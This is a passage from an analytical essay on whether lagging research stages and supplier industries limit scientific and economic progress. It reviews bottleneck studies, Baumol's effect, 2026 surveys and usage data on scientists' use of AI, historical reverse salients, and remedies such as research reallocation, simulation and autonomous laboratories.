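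The result also depends heavily on computers and electronics. Excluding them makes the estimated effect larger but five times less precise, and in the version with industry trends it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A bottleneck theory would predict some of this, because removing the fastest industries removes most of the imbalance.

### Which industries look like bottlenecks

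Acemoglu and colleagues used their estimates to pick out the industries that matter most. The table gives examples for 1997 to 2007.

| Role | Examples | How they chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Running ahead | Electronic computers, computer storage devices, semiconductors | Their growth adds most to the imbalance among suppliers |
| Bottlenecks | Pharmaceutical preparations, basic chemicals, printed circuit assembly, turbine generators | Faster growth here would do most to reduce the imbalance |
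| Held back | Surgical and medical instruments, gas engines, industrial valves | Large industries whose suppliers progress very unevenly |

(The paper's introduction names basic inorganic chemicals and its results section names basic organic chemicals, so it is unclear whether one is a slip or both belong on the list.)

An industry counts as a bottleneck if it grew slowly and other manufacturers buy enough from it to affect the imbalance, even if no engineer reported a shortage. The pharmaceutical figures come from a survey of manufacturing plants, so they measure how efficiently drug factories turn inputs into medicines, not how hard it is to discover a drug or test it in patients.

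Surgical and medical instruments are more relevant to science. Their makers presumably combine fast-improving electronics with metals, plastics and coatings that improve much more slowly. If makers of laboratory instruments use the same mix, slow progress in materials could affect biology through the instruments biologists buy, and this dependence would not appear in biologists' references.

Productivity growth has become more uneven across manufacturing industries. Its variance rose from about 0.002 before the mid-1970s to about 0.006 in recent decades, and computers and electronics account for much of the rise. The estimates imply that if the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977 to 1987 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown by 6.5 percent in each five-year period between 1997 and 2007 instead of 3.3 percent.

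Those figures are fragile. An April 2023 draft by Acemoglu and colleagues, which weighted industries by real value added, gave 3.1 percent for the scenario with less imbalance and −1.6 percent for actual growth over the same years. In the published version, which weights industries by sales, the actual growth that the theory has to explain is positive.

Another scenario slows the ten fastest-growing industries by a fifth and speeds up the slower half enough to keep average growth the same. Productivity growth in manufacturing then rises by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 in the draft. All of this gain comes from progress in the slower industries. In the model, progress by any supplier is useful, so slowing computer makers without speeding up other industries would gain nothing.

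Whether a government could carry out such a rebalancing depends on why some industries are slow. If they are slow because investors neglect them, moving research money to them could raise overall growth. If their problems are harder, the same money would produce less progress there, and average growth might fall.

### The same test on patents

A test using patents is closer to research. Acemoglu and colleagues sorted patents filed in the United States into 633 technology classes and used citations to identify which classes each one draws ideas from. They then asked whether a class produced fewer patents when patenting grew unevenly among the classes it cites.

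A one-standard-deviation increase in the upstream variance went with patent growth that was 0.042 lower in logarithms, or roughly 4 percentage points, over about five years. That is nearly half the average growth of 0.09. Firms that cited unevenly growing classes also generally applied for fewer new patents, but one estimate that compared each firm only with its own past gave the opposite result.

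This improves on *Innovation Network* because it allows one upstream technology to hold back the use of another. But the effect is weak in two of the checks. When the data include only patents from US firms, it shrinks by two thirds and could easily be due to chance. When the data exclude the section of the classification that contains computing, it shrinks almost to zero, from −0.96 to −0.10.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that computing is the clearest case of the imbalance they are studying. That is reasonable, but the section they removed covers all of physics, including measuring instruments and optics as well as computers, so removing it cannot show whether the result depends on computing or on instruments. For a theory about science, it would be worth removing each separately.

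### The dispute over the productivity data

Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, find the idea interesting but do not accept that the data establish it. Their first objection concerns the history that *Bottlenecks* tries to explain. US productivity growth slowed after the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. The detailed manufacturing data in *Bottlenecks* differ greatly from other datasets and do not show these changes. This matters because *Bottlenecks* finds a heavy drag from 1997 to 2007, and the first part of that period is usually remembered as a boom.

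Fernald and Piga also found anomalies in the data on how much each industry spends on labour, capital and materials. Correcting them, if anything, strengthened the paper's results. But when they repeated the analysis with data that were better but divided the economy into fewer industries, the main result reversed, and uneven progress among suppliers was "if anything, good for growth".

The published version of *Bottlenecks* answers part of this. It applies Fernald's proposed correction to the spending shares, and the results barely change. It also analyzes nine countries, including the United States, with only 30 industries in each. The estimated effect in that analysis is −0.82, close to the US figure, so a coarse division into industries does not by itself reverse the result. The paper does not explain the mismatch with the usual history of US productivity.

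Neither dataset is ideal. Detailed data can separate semiconductors from electronic connectors, which grew at very different rates. Combining the two into one electronics industry hides that imbalance. But detailed data are noisier, and their oddities may produce patterns that are not real. Fernald and Piga reasonably conclude that the harm from unbalanced innovation is a conjecture, not a proven fact. The finding that industries do better when their suppliers improve on average is much better supported than the finding that they suffer when suppliers improve unevenly.

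### Slow industries that nobody has to wait for

An industry with slow productivity growth can reduce a country's growth even if no other industry uses its products. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus looked for this mechanism, which Baumol described, in US industries from 1948 to 2001. He reports that prices in stagnant industries rose relative to those in other industries, while their relative real output fell. These industries still came to make up a larger share of the economy, which lowered overall productivity growth by roughly half a percentage point a year.

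A product's relative output can fall while its share of spending rises if the elasticity of substitution is between 0 and 1. As the product becomes more expensive, customers buy relatively less of it, but they do not cut back enough to stop its share of their spending from rising.

This differs from a bottleneck. Suppose productivity grows by 4 percent a year in one half of an economy and not at all in the other, so overall growth is 2 percent. If the stagnant part expands to 70 percent of the economy, overall growth falls to 1.2 percent, although productivity in the fast industries still grows by 4 percent a year. In *Bottlenecks*, slow suppliers would reduce productivity growth in the fast industries too.

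Economists can see both supply bottlenecks and Baumol's effect in national statistics at once, but the two call for different remedies. Better batteries could help car makers innovate, while more productive hairdressers would raise average productivity without helping anyone design a car. The evidence for Baumol's effect is stronger than the evidence for supply bottlenecks because it needs fewer assumptions. Economists have to measure prices and output by industry, but they don't have to establish whether one industry's progress causes another's.

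For science, the counterpart of Baumol's effect would be a rising share of researchers and money going to slow work such as trials. That could happen even if no laboratory ever had to wait for another. A rising share of spending on experiments is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that experiments are delaying theory.

### From industries to sciences

A scientific field's productivity is even harder to measure than an industry's, because a field has no sales to compare with its costs. The obvious substitutes are poor. Counting papers favours fields that split their results into many small papers, and counting citations favours large fields whose members cite each other. Patents are the best compromise so far, because inventors pay for them and examiners check that they are new, but mathematics and ecology produce few.

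A car maker that needs a better battery can offer to pay for one, which gives battery firms a reason to improve, but an astronomer waiting for a telescope or a physician waiting for a test for early dementia usually can't create that incentive. Industries might therefore clear their bottlenecks faster than sciences do, and if so, the estimates from industry would be too low for science. The estimates could also be too high, because much of what one science supplies to another is reusable knowledge.

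AI has sped up mathematics much more than medicine, so the gaps between fields in 2026 may also be wider than those in the industrial data. The approximation in *Bottlenecks* already fails for suppliers as far ahead as the fastest computer makers. Putting mathematics and clinical trials into the same equation would mean extrapolating beyond the range where it makes sense.

Studies of research do not show whether lagging fields limit overall progress. Ahmadpoor and Jones's estimates describe collaborators on a project, not links between fields, and the 2026 network model by Davidson and colleagues does not separate mathematics from medicine.

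A direct test would repeat the regression in *Bottlenecks* for scientific fields, with better data on which fields depend on which. Methods sections list the instruments, cell lines and chemicals a laboratory used, and a language model could extract them from millions of papers. Grant accounts and purchasing records would show what the laboratories paid for. Researchers could then measure whether a field slows down when some of the fields it depends on advance quickly and others do not.

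Future tests would need to separate cause from coincidence, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest using sudden events that affect some technologies at a particular time. Under their theory, once a lagging industry catches up, the industries that depend on it should advance rapidly, as they think happened after the transistor and the lithium-ion battery. The arrival of direct electron detectors in structural biology would make a good test case. Laboratories received these new cameras at different times, and only some already had good samples, software and computing power. If the camera was the bottleneck, the well-equipped laboratories should have gained the most from it, and should have gained little from better software before it arrived.

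## Whether untested ideas are piling up at the slow stages

Patents and industry accounts record research years after it happens. Surveys of scientists and records of how they use AI provide more recent evidence. By late 2026, several studies had used these sources to examine how research is done, and they bear on the worry that AI helps scientists produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them.

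### What a stall would look like

When one stage of research can't keep up, work collects in front of it, and people at later stages run short of things to do. The slow stage also takes a growing share of money and staff, because the other stages get cheaper.

A hypothetical laboratory can run 12 tests a year. Its researchers used to have 10 ideas a year, a tenth of them right, and could test them all. With AI, they have 40 ideas a year.

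| | Ideas a year | Tests run | Tests that succeed | Confirmed results | Added to the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| With AI, testing ideas at random | 40 | 12 | 10% | 1.2 | 28 |
| With AI, choosing ideas well | 40 | 12 | 30% | 3.6 | 28 |

Once the laboratory is testing as many ideas as it can, only better choices of what to test can raise the number of confirmed results. In this example, they could raise it from 1.2 a year under random testing to 3.6. After three years, the backlog holds 84 ideas, or seven years' work. If another team could turn four confirmed results a year into something useful, random testing would leave that team idle more than two thirds of the time.

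The laboratory can confirm at most 12 results a year, and choosing more carefully which ideas to test would not be enough to reach that number. If a tenth of the 40 ideas are right, it can confirm only four.

The backlog grows by 28 ideas a year however the researchers choose which ideas to test, but their choices affect how many of those ideas are correct. If they choose at random, the backlog gains an average of 2.8 correct ideas a year, and doubling the number of tests would double the number of confirmed results. If they choose well, it gains only 0.4, and extra tests would find almost no more correct ideas. A growing backlog is therefore weak evidence that a shortage of tests limits progress, unless someone also knows how good the waiting ideas are.

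### What 637 scientists reported

In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published evidence on backlogs. They surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, used software to pick out scientific work from about 15 million interactions with Google's AI model Gemini, and compiled an inventory of about 2,690 specialised models, such as programs that predict protein structures or the weather.

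Scientists use general AI models like Gemini mostly for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions and simulations in a particular subject. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed use AI every day. They said it saves them an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

Some of the answers in the table come from Hall, and others come from Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

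| What scientists said | Share |
|---|---|
| Their main bottleneck moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | 44% |
| Their main constraint is physical experiments or data collection | Nearly 25% overall, about 33% in physical sciences and engineering |
| Their backlog of untested hypotheses grew | 41% |
| Their backlog shrank | About 25% |
| They spend more than a tenth of the time AI saves on checking its output | Nearly 90% of those who save time |
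| They spend more than a quarter of it on checking | 46% of those who save time |

Fewer than a quarter of the scientists named experiments or data collection, so nearly half of those who reported a move to later stages must have meant another late stage, perhaps checking or publication.

How researchers check an AI's output depends on their field. A mathematician reviews a proof and a computer scientist reviews a program, but a biologist may have to run an experiment, in which case checking the output means testing the hypothesis. Researchers in health and life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking.

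The shrinking backlogs would make sense where AI also speeds up testing or helps researchers discard weak ideas sooner.

In a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so the 16-point gap between growing and shrinking backlogs would be too large to attribute to chance. But these scientists came from online panels, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Only 7 percent of the sample, about 46 people, rarely or never use AI, which is too few to show whether backlogs also grew without it.

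The scientists also judged their own backlogs and time savings. They could say a backlog "grew" whether it went from ten ideas to eleven or from ten to forty, and a scientist whose laboratory had lost a technician could report growth for that reason alone. Seven hours is only about 15 percent of a 45-hour week, although an hour spent with AI may produce many more ideas than an hour without it. The survey is good evidence that growing backlogs are more common than shrinking ones among scientists who use AI, but poor evidence of how large the backlogs are or what caused them.

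### Which research tasks get help from AI

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on usage records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. It sorts about 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model by field and task. Gathering data takes up 28.6 percent of research time but only about 12 percent of the sessions, according to Park's detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Writing takes up 16 percent of research time and 32 percent of sessions in the general version of Claude. Analysing data takes up 27.6 percent of research time and 48.1 percent of sessions in Claude Code, the version for programmers.

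The differences between fields follow the same pattern. Computer scientists make up 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but account for 32.7 percent of Claude Code sessions. Chemists and medical researchers account for a smaller share of Claude use than of researchers. The research team also had a language model score how well AI could perform each task. The highest-scoring fifth of tasks had a share of scientists' Claude use two to four times its share of their working time. Scientists hardly used Claude for the lowest-scoring fifth, which includes most physical work.

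These figures are approximate. A language model assigned each session to a field and a task, and in a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts it chose the right field 83 percent of the time and the right task 69 percent of the time. The working times come from a catalogue of research tasks that two economists compiled, also with a language model. The number of sessions is a poor measure of speed, since one session may replace a month of work and another a few minutes.

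OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster.

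Anthropic's team put its figures into an economic model and ran scenarios for statistics and computer science, two fields with little physical work. In one scenario, AI with its present abilities roughly doubles research output. In another, AI takes over every step that isn't physical, and output rises by up to 15 or 16 times. The team notes that both results depend on its assumptions.

### Fields that can test ideas on a computer

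Mathematicians and computer scientists can often test an idea and move on to the next using only a computer. To show how fast such a field can move, DeBardeleben counted records in the degree–diameter problem. The problem is to build the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links (the degree) and any two points are at most a given number of steps apart (the diameter).

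If each point can have at most three links and every point must be reachable from every other in at most two steps, the largest possible network has 10 points. A point has at most three neighbours, and each neighbour leads to at most two more points, so the total is at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. For most larger combinations nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians keep a public table of the largest networks found. A computer can check a new entry by counting links and steps.

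The table covers 126 combinations of degree and diameter. Between January and 7 October 2026, its keepers logged 192 new records across 80 of the combinations, an average of 2.4 each. DeBardeleben's chart shows an abrupt rise in 2026, when new AI systems for such problems were also appearing. He cautions that the logs for earlier years are incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the rise. A new record also counts the same whether the network is larger by one point or by a thousand.

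Even here, a queue can form at a later stage. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs come in formal code that a computer can check. The others may contain errors, and people still have to understand the results and connect them to earlier work. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Thang Luong, who led the company's work on a proof-writing program, warns of "proof indigestion". Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can also run short of computing power and good data.

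In biology, untested ideas start to pile up sooner. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind program that proposes hypotheses. Within two days it returned five explanations and ranked the team's own first. Google DeepMind estimates that an early hint would have saved the team years, but the team would still have needed experiments to find out which of the five was right.

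Other biologists have had similar experiences with the early stages of a project. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes how Co-Scientist and a rival program, Robin, each took hours to do reading and data interpretation that would typically take a team weeks or months. Robin found a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, adding one more candidate for the slow stages that follow.

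### What becomes scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people. He then names four things that would still limit science.

Researchers have to choose which ideas deserve computing time, and later which deserve laboratory time. The second choice needs a stronger case, because nobody can copy or recover an instrument's time once a project has used it. Judging projects one at a time can also hide the fact that several sensible ones depend on the same false premise.

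Physical access also includes the work around a measurement. Someone may have to prepare a sample and pass a safety review before the instrument runs, and the data are of little use unless someone records its state.

Researchers then have to establish what the evidence supports, a step DeBardeleben calls validation. An AI can write a detailed answer in seconds, while the measurements behind it may take weeks. A reviewer has to be able to trace each conclusion back to those measurements. In a long debate among AI agents, even the supervising scientist may lose track of what the agents concluded.

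The fourth limit is institutional choice. The experiment that would teach researchers the most may do little for an urgent problem, so somebody has to decide whether to put learning or the urgent problem first. A person or an organisation also has to accept the risk and answer for the outcome, even when AI can estimate that risk.

Money can ease some of these limits more readily than others. A government can pay for another microscope, but the money won't make people agree on what to use it for. Of the four limits, selection seems the most likely to ease with better AI, because so much of it is reasoning.

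Google DeepMind reaches a similar view from interviews with ten of its own researchers and engineers. It argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to generate while tests remain slow and expensive, so the gap between the two is widening in most disciplines. It says many scientists already struggle to get enough time in facilities. It wants governments to invest in public laboratories and to rent out bench space and instrument time to researchers with predictions to test. It has also set up its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London.

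Both arguments rest on examples and expert judgement, and both sources have a stake in the matter. DeBardeleben works at a national laboratory and concludes that national laboratories could become especially valuable, while Google DeepMind makes programs that produce the ideas. Both may be right, but figures on idle capacity or laboratory budgets would be more convincing, and these are scarce. Slower enrolment in clinical trials is consistent with a backlog of untested ideas, although AI may not have caused it.

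### Whether the waiting ideas are worth testing

A sceptic could accept that backlogs are growing but deny that they matter. If ideas take almost no effort to produce, researchers will write down many that they would once have dismissed, and leaving most of these untested does little harm to science. Google DeepMind itself says that most scientists have never been short of ideas and that the hard part is knowing which to pursue. A laboratory that was already working at capacity before AI arrived gains little from having more ideas to test.

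GNoME's catalogue of predicted crystals fits this reading well. Chemists have not tried to make most of its 381,000 stable structures, and Cheetham and Seshadri found little worth making in the samples they examined.

Evans (2026) offers broader evidence in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. Researchers who wrote 121,640 preprints in social science, medicine, chemistry and biology were invited to judge AI ideas based on their own work, and 6,749 responded. They rated how novel and feasible each idea was, how likely it was to be true, and whether they would adopt it. Simpler language models kept producing similar ideas, while models that reason at length before answering produced a wider range. No model proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect doesn't exist, unless prompted to.

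If many of the ideas in a backlog are variations on one theme, a single experiment might settle several of them, so the backlog's length overstates how many experiments are needed. DeBardeleben cites a related experiment in which a program generated ideas over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts stopped moving further from its starting point, though it kept finding new connections among them.

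However, ratings are a weak substitute for tests. Evans found that scientists favour ideas that resemble their own, so a low rating may only mean that an idea is unfamiliar.

Laboratory results are better evidence, and some favour AI. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two from the literature, and Co-Scientist suggested three others. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to show whether Peltz or Co-Scientist chooses better, but Co-Scientist's suggestions were clearly worth testing.

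Protein design provides a larger sample. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that two versions of Claude designed new proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 percent of the individual designs worked. A laboratory with hit rates like these has good reason to want more tests. But this may be an unusually favourable case, because protein designers can draw on decades of measured structures. A protein that attaches to its target is also still far from being a drug.

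So the sceptical reading seems right for lists of crystals and wrong for protein designs, but for most fields nobody knows. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not look at the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, though he suspects many are worth considering.

Computer programs that could sort good ideas from bad would help, but current ones do it poorly. Evans found only weak agreement between automated judges and experts. A small model trained on the scientists' own ratings beat the best existing automated judges by up to 27 percent, but it predicts which ideas scientists rate highly, and those may not be the ones that turn out to be true. In the laboratory with 12 tests a year, the rise from 1.2 to 3.6 confirmed results requires the researchers to identify nine of every ten correct ideas before testing any, and no sorting method described here comes close to that.

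Testing a random sample of a backlog is the surest way to learn what it contains. Google DeepMind already pays independent scientists to run laboratory tests of hypotheses that its agents helped produce. If it also paid for tests of a random sample of the hypotheses those scientists had passed over, the results would show how many good ideas are in the backlog. If few of the sampled hypotheses succeeded, more laboratory capacity would do little good.

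A rising hit rate would need careful interpretation too, because a laboratory can go from 10 to 30 percent either by choosing better ideas or by testing ones whose answers it can nearly guess. The number of confirmed results triples either way, but in the second case the laboratory learns much less from each one. About half of the scientists in the Google survey said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, though most also said it had made their field more ambitious. DeBardeleben proposes that facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their work. Most of those experiments would probably fail to overturn anything, so following this advice might lower a laboratory's hit rate.

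## How a lagging field can be bypassed or brought up to speed

A laboratory with a seven-year backlog has good reason to look for faster ways of testing, and so do companies that could sell it the equipment. Slow fields therefore don't always stay slow. People can move into them from faster fields, and funders can pay for the tools they lack. Calculations can replace some experiments, and robots can carry out others.

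### Effort moves to the bottleneck

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, argued that engineers usually find their next problem in the machinery they already work with. The desire to cut costs cannot alone explain which problems they choose, because every business has that desire. When one part of a machine improves, its owner cannot benefit fully until the other parts catch up. Rosenberg called such pressures "focusing devices".

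In 1900, for example, Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited a steel alloy in Paris that stayed hard when hot. Tools made from it cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with 18 to 22 before. Existing lathes could not withstand the strain or run their other parts fast enough. Over the next decade, manufacturers redesigned the frames, drives and controls. Some of these changes went well beyond what the new steel required, such as letting operators change speed by shifting a lever.

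The historian Thomas Hughes found the same pattern in *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of how electricity networks grew. He called the lagging part a "reverse salient", a phrase he had heard a professor use about the front line at Verdun in the First World War. In a 1985 interview with American Heritage, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes gave the example of Edison's lamps, whose filaments burned out too soon. Until Edison could make them last, nobody could develop the rest of the lighting system. Many people worked on such obstacles and often solved them independently at about the same time, according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020).

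Sometimes the lagging part never catches up, and engineers replace the system around it. Edison's direct-current networks could not carry power far at a reasonable cost. A three-wire design reduced the cost, but the problem went away only when the industry adopted alternating current.

The wait for relief has ranged from a few years to several decades.

| What people needed | When the need was clear | When they got it |
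|---|---|---|
| An accurately bored cylinder for James Watt's steam engine | 1769, when Watt patented the design | About 1775, from John Wilkinson's boring mill |
| Machine tools strong enough for high-speed steel | 1900 | Over the next ten years |
| An electronic replacement for telephone relays | Late 1930s | 1947 for the transistor, 1965 for an exchange that used it |
| A battery for a mass-market electric car | 1970s | About 2010 |

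Telephone exchanges once connected calls with mechanical relays, which were slow and wore out. Vacuum tubes were faster but used a lot of power and burned out. Mervin Kelly, who directed research at Bell Labs, wanted an electronic switch without these faults. Researchers there made the first transistor in December 1947, after wartime work on radar had produced much purer germanium and silicon. The telephone company did not open its first regular exchange with transistorised control until 1965.

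How long batteries held back the electric car depends on the starting date. Chicago Booth Review's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* (2023) puts the delay at more than a decade after the Toyota Prius hybrid of 1997. But Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at Exxon, had described a rechargeable lithium battery in 1976, 34 years before Nissan launched its electric Leaf. Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for portable electronics, whose buyers would pay a high price for a small battery. So the car makers' bottleneck eased partly because another industry had a use for the same product. US clean-energy laws also helped by reviving car makers' interest in the 1990s, and in 2009 Congress set aside billions of dollars for better batteries and charging stations.

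In all four cases, the lagging field eventually caught up or was bypassed. But a list of solved problems leaves out failures, such as the search for a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure, which physicists pursued for much of the twentieth century without finding one. Rosenberg admitted that historical examples prove nothing by themselves.

He also argued that focusing devices had worked better in factories than on farms because a factory's engineers both see the problem and have the skills to solve it, whereas a farmer with a failing crop is not usually a geneticist or a soil chemist. Many farming problems went unsolved until governments founded agricultural colleges and trained such specialists. Much of science is more like farming in this respect. For example, a physician who regularly needs a test for early dementia cannot design one.

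### What happens when researchers move

Suppose 100 researchers are split equally between two fields, and each researcher produces one unit of results a year. Every discovery requires one unit from each field, so the two fields together make 50 discoveries a year. AI then makes the first field ten times as productive. If nobody moves, the first field produces 500 units but the second still produces 50, so the total stays at 50 discoveries a year.

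If researchers move until the two fields match, *x* of them remain in the fast field, where

10*x* = 100 − *x*.

That leaves about 9 researchers in the fast field and 91 in the slow one, and output rises to about 91. Output cannot pass 100, however productive the fast field becomes, because the slow field could produce only 100 even with every researcher working in it.

These figures hold only if a mathematician who becomes a biologist is immediately as productive as the biologists already there. If those who move are only half as productive as their new colleagues, the best option is to move about 43 people, which raises output to 71, and the ceiling falls to 75. The shift also takes about twenty years if it happens only through retirement and hiring, with two posts a year passing from the fast field to the slow one. And if the slow field is short of instruments instead of people, the newcomers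 just join the queue to use them.

After the move, the greatest gains come from making the slow field more productive. Doubling its productivity would raise output from 91 to 167, provided some researchers moved back to the fast field. Another tenfold improvement in the fast field would raise output only to 99.

### Paying for the fields that others build on

A company whose discoveries help other fields seldom collects the full benefit, so it does too little of that research. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, calculated how a government should divide a fixed number of researchers between fields to correct this. In their model, each field's best share is a weighted average of consumer demand for its products and its "innovation centrality", which is high for fields whose discoveries help many others, directly or through a chain of further discoveries. The more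 a government cares about the distant future, the more weight it should give to centrality.

They measured centrality using citations in over 36 million patents filed worldwide between 1976 and 2020, and found medical science, computing and semiconductors among the most central of 131 patent classes. *Innovation Network* had placed drugs near the edge of its network, but the medical science class also covers surgical and diagnostic equipment, which may explain the difference.

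Liu and Ma also improved on the earlier evidence that progress flows downstream by using changes in research taxes, which make some industries invent more for reasons unrelated to demand for their products. When such a change increased invention in one industry, the industries that cite its patents later invented more too, but the industries whose patents it cites did not.

The cost of a poor division of researchers rises with the sum, over all fields, of

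best share × ln(best share / actual share).

If the best division between two fields is 60:40 and the actual one is 50:50, the sum is 0.02. If the actual division is 30:70, the sum is 0.19. The error is three times as large, but the sum is more than nine times as large, so a government gains most by correcting large errors and needs to get the division only roughly right. In the June 2024 version of the paper, moving to the best division would be worth a permanent rise in consumption of about 8 percent in the United States and 5.6 percent in Japan. The US gain is 19.6 percent in the abstract published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, so the exact size is uncertain.

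In Liu and Ma's basic model, the best division of researchers among fields stays the same no matter how far one field falls behind another. This is because a 1 percent advance in a fast field always helps its neighbours by the same percentage, even if a slow field has hardly advanced. The right response to a lag is therefore to move nobody, whereas in the example with 100 researchers it was to move 41. Their results help show which fields deserve steady support, but are a poor guide to which field is the bottleneck this year.

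National interests also complicate funding for central fields. About 70 percent of the citations in US patents are to other US patents, but the domestic share is well below half in China, South Korea and Germany. A country that gets most of its knowledge from abroad serves its own interests better by spending less on central fields and letting others pay for them. If many countries did this, the fields that everyone relies on would be underfunded.

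### A list of missing tools

The non-profit Convergent Research asks scientists what is holding their field back, to identify needed tools that nobody has built. Patent citations cannot reveal this need. Its founders, Marblestone and Gamick, estimate in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that science lacks perhaps 100 to 200 basic capabilities that are too large for a university laboratory to build and not profitable enough for a company.

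To build them, Convergent Research sets up temporary organisations, each with 10 to 30 staff and $20 million to $50 million to spend over three to seven years. At those prices, the whole list would cost $2 billion to $10 billion. Since 2021 the group has raised almost $400 million and launched almost a dozen organisations. One aims to make it a hundred times cheaper to map the wiring of a brain. Another has described ways to measure the proteins in nearly 30 times as many samples at once.

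In April 2025, Convergent Research published a list called the *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, which states that it is far from complete. Its entries range from the specific and practical, such as a public archive of how people have made materials, including failed attempts, to ideas closer to science fiction, such as putting travellers to sleep for journeys beyond the solar system. The map is more useful as a source of proposals than as a measure of how much science is missing.

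The best example so far is Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013. Convergent Research identified it early as a tool that would help all of mathematics, and one of Convergent's organisations has developed Lean since 2023. In November 2026, Lean allowed mathematicians to check the new proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day of its release. A shortage of human referees could easily have delayed the check for years.

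Marblestone and Gamick describe what went wrong elsewhere. They first gave each team fixed technical targets years in advance, but research proved too unpredictable for that. Some scientists struggled to manage a growing staff or to release a tool before it felt perfect. Raising more money halfway through a project was hard. They also learned that a working prototype changes little unless somebody persuades a whole field to use it. Most of the organisations are too young for anyone to tell whether they have sped up the fields they serve.

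### Calculation in place of experiment

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. For the next three decades, its weapons laboratories relied on simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. They could compare the simulations with records of more than a thousand earlier explosions, and they kept doing smaller experiments on parts and materials. This is probably the most demanding case of calculation replacing a whole class of experiments.

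Simulation can also fail, as it did at one of the same laboratories. In 2009 Lawrence Livermore opened the National Ignition Facility, which uses lasers to fuse hydrogen. Simulations had suggested that a few years of experiments would be enough to ignite the fuel, but the fuel did not release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target until December 2022. The facility's physicists understood the relevant laws well, but they had few measurements from such extreme conditions to correct the simulations.

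Researchers can calculate how many experiments a simulation can save. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the average strength of a large family of alloys. It simulates all of them, makes and tests a random few, and uses the differences between simulated and measured strengths to correct the simulated average. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the laboratory needs 1 − ρ² times as many tests as it would without the simulation to reach the same precision.

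| Correlation between simulation and measurement | Tests needed in place of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 2 |

A simulation therefore lets the laboratory avoid nearly all of its testing if it is excellent, but very little if it is mediocre. The laboratory can learn how well the simulation's predictions correlate with real results only by testing some alloys, and a correlation measured on familiar alloys may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

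Using a simulation to find the best alloy is harder than using it to estimate the average, because the alloys with the highest simulated scores tend to be those whose scores are too high. If the simulation's errors are as large as the true differences between alloys, about half of a top candidate's apparent advantage over the average is error. Simulating ten times as many candidates produces higher top scores, but about half of the apparent advantage is still error. This helps to explain why chemists who check a huge catalogue of predicted crystals can be disappointed.

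Calculation works best when researchers know the governing laws and have enough computing power to solve the equations, or when they have many measurements of similar things. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures collected over decades. Materials science has no comparable data for most useful properties. In its map, Convergent Research notes that the field's main databases consist mostly of simulations, and calls for an open collection of mechanical, thermal and electrical measurements on millions of samples. This would take a great deal of laboratory work, but is intended to save even more later.

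### Laboratories that run themselves

Machines may be able to speed up slow work that has to be done in a laboratory. A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, has been running for three years. Its robots make and identify powders, and also measure how easily ions pass through possible battery materials, according to Sisson's *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (2026).

Sisson reports that A-Lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Running around the clock accounts for a factor of only about four, since a week has 168 hours and a person works about 40 of them. Much of the rest probably comes from handling many samples at once, because automation doesn't make a powder in a furnace react faster. The figure is therefore a better measure of how many experiments the lab can do than of how long each one takes.

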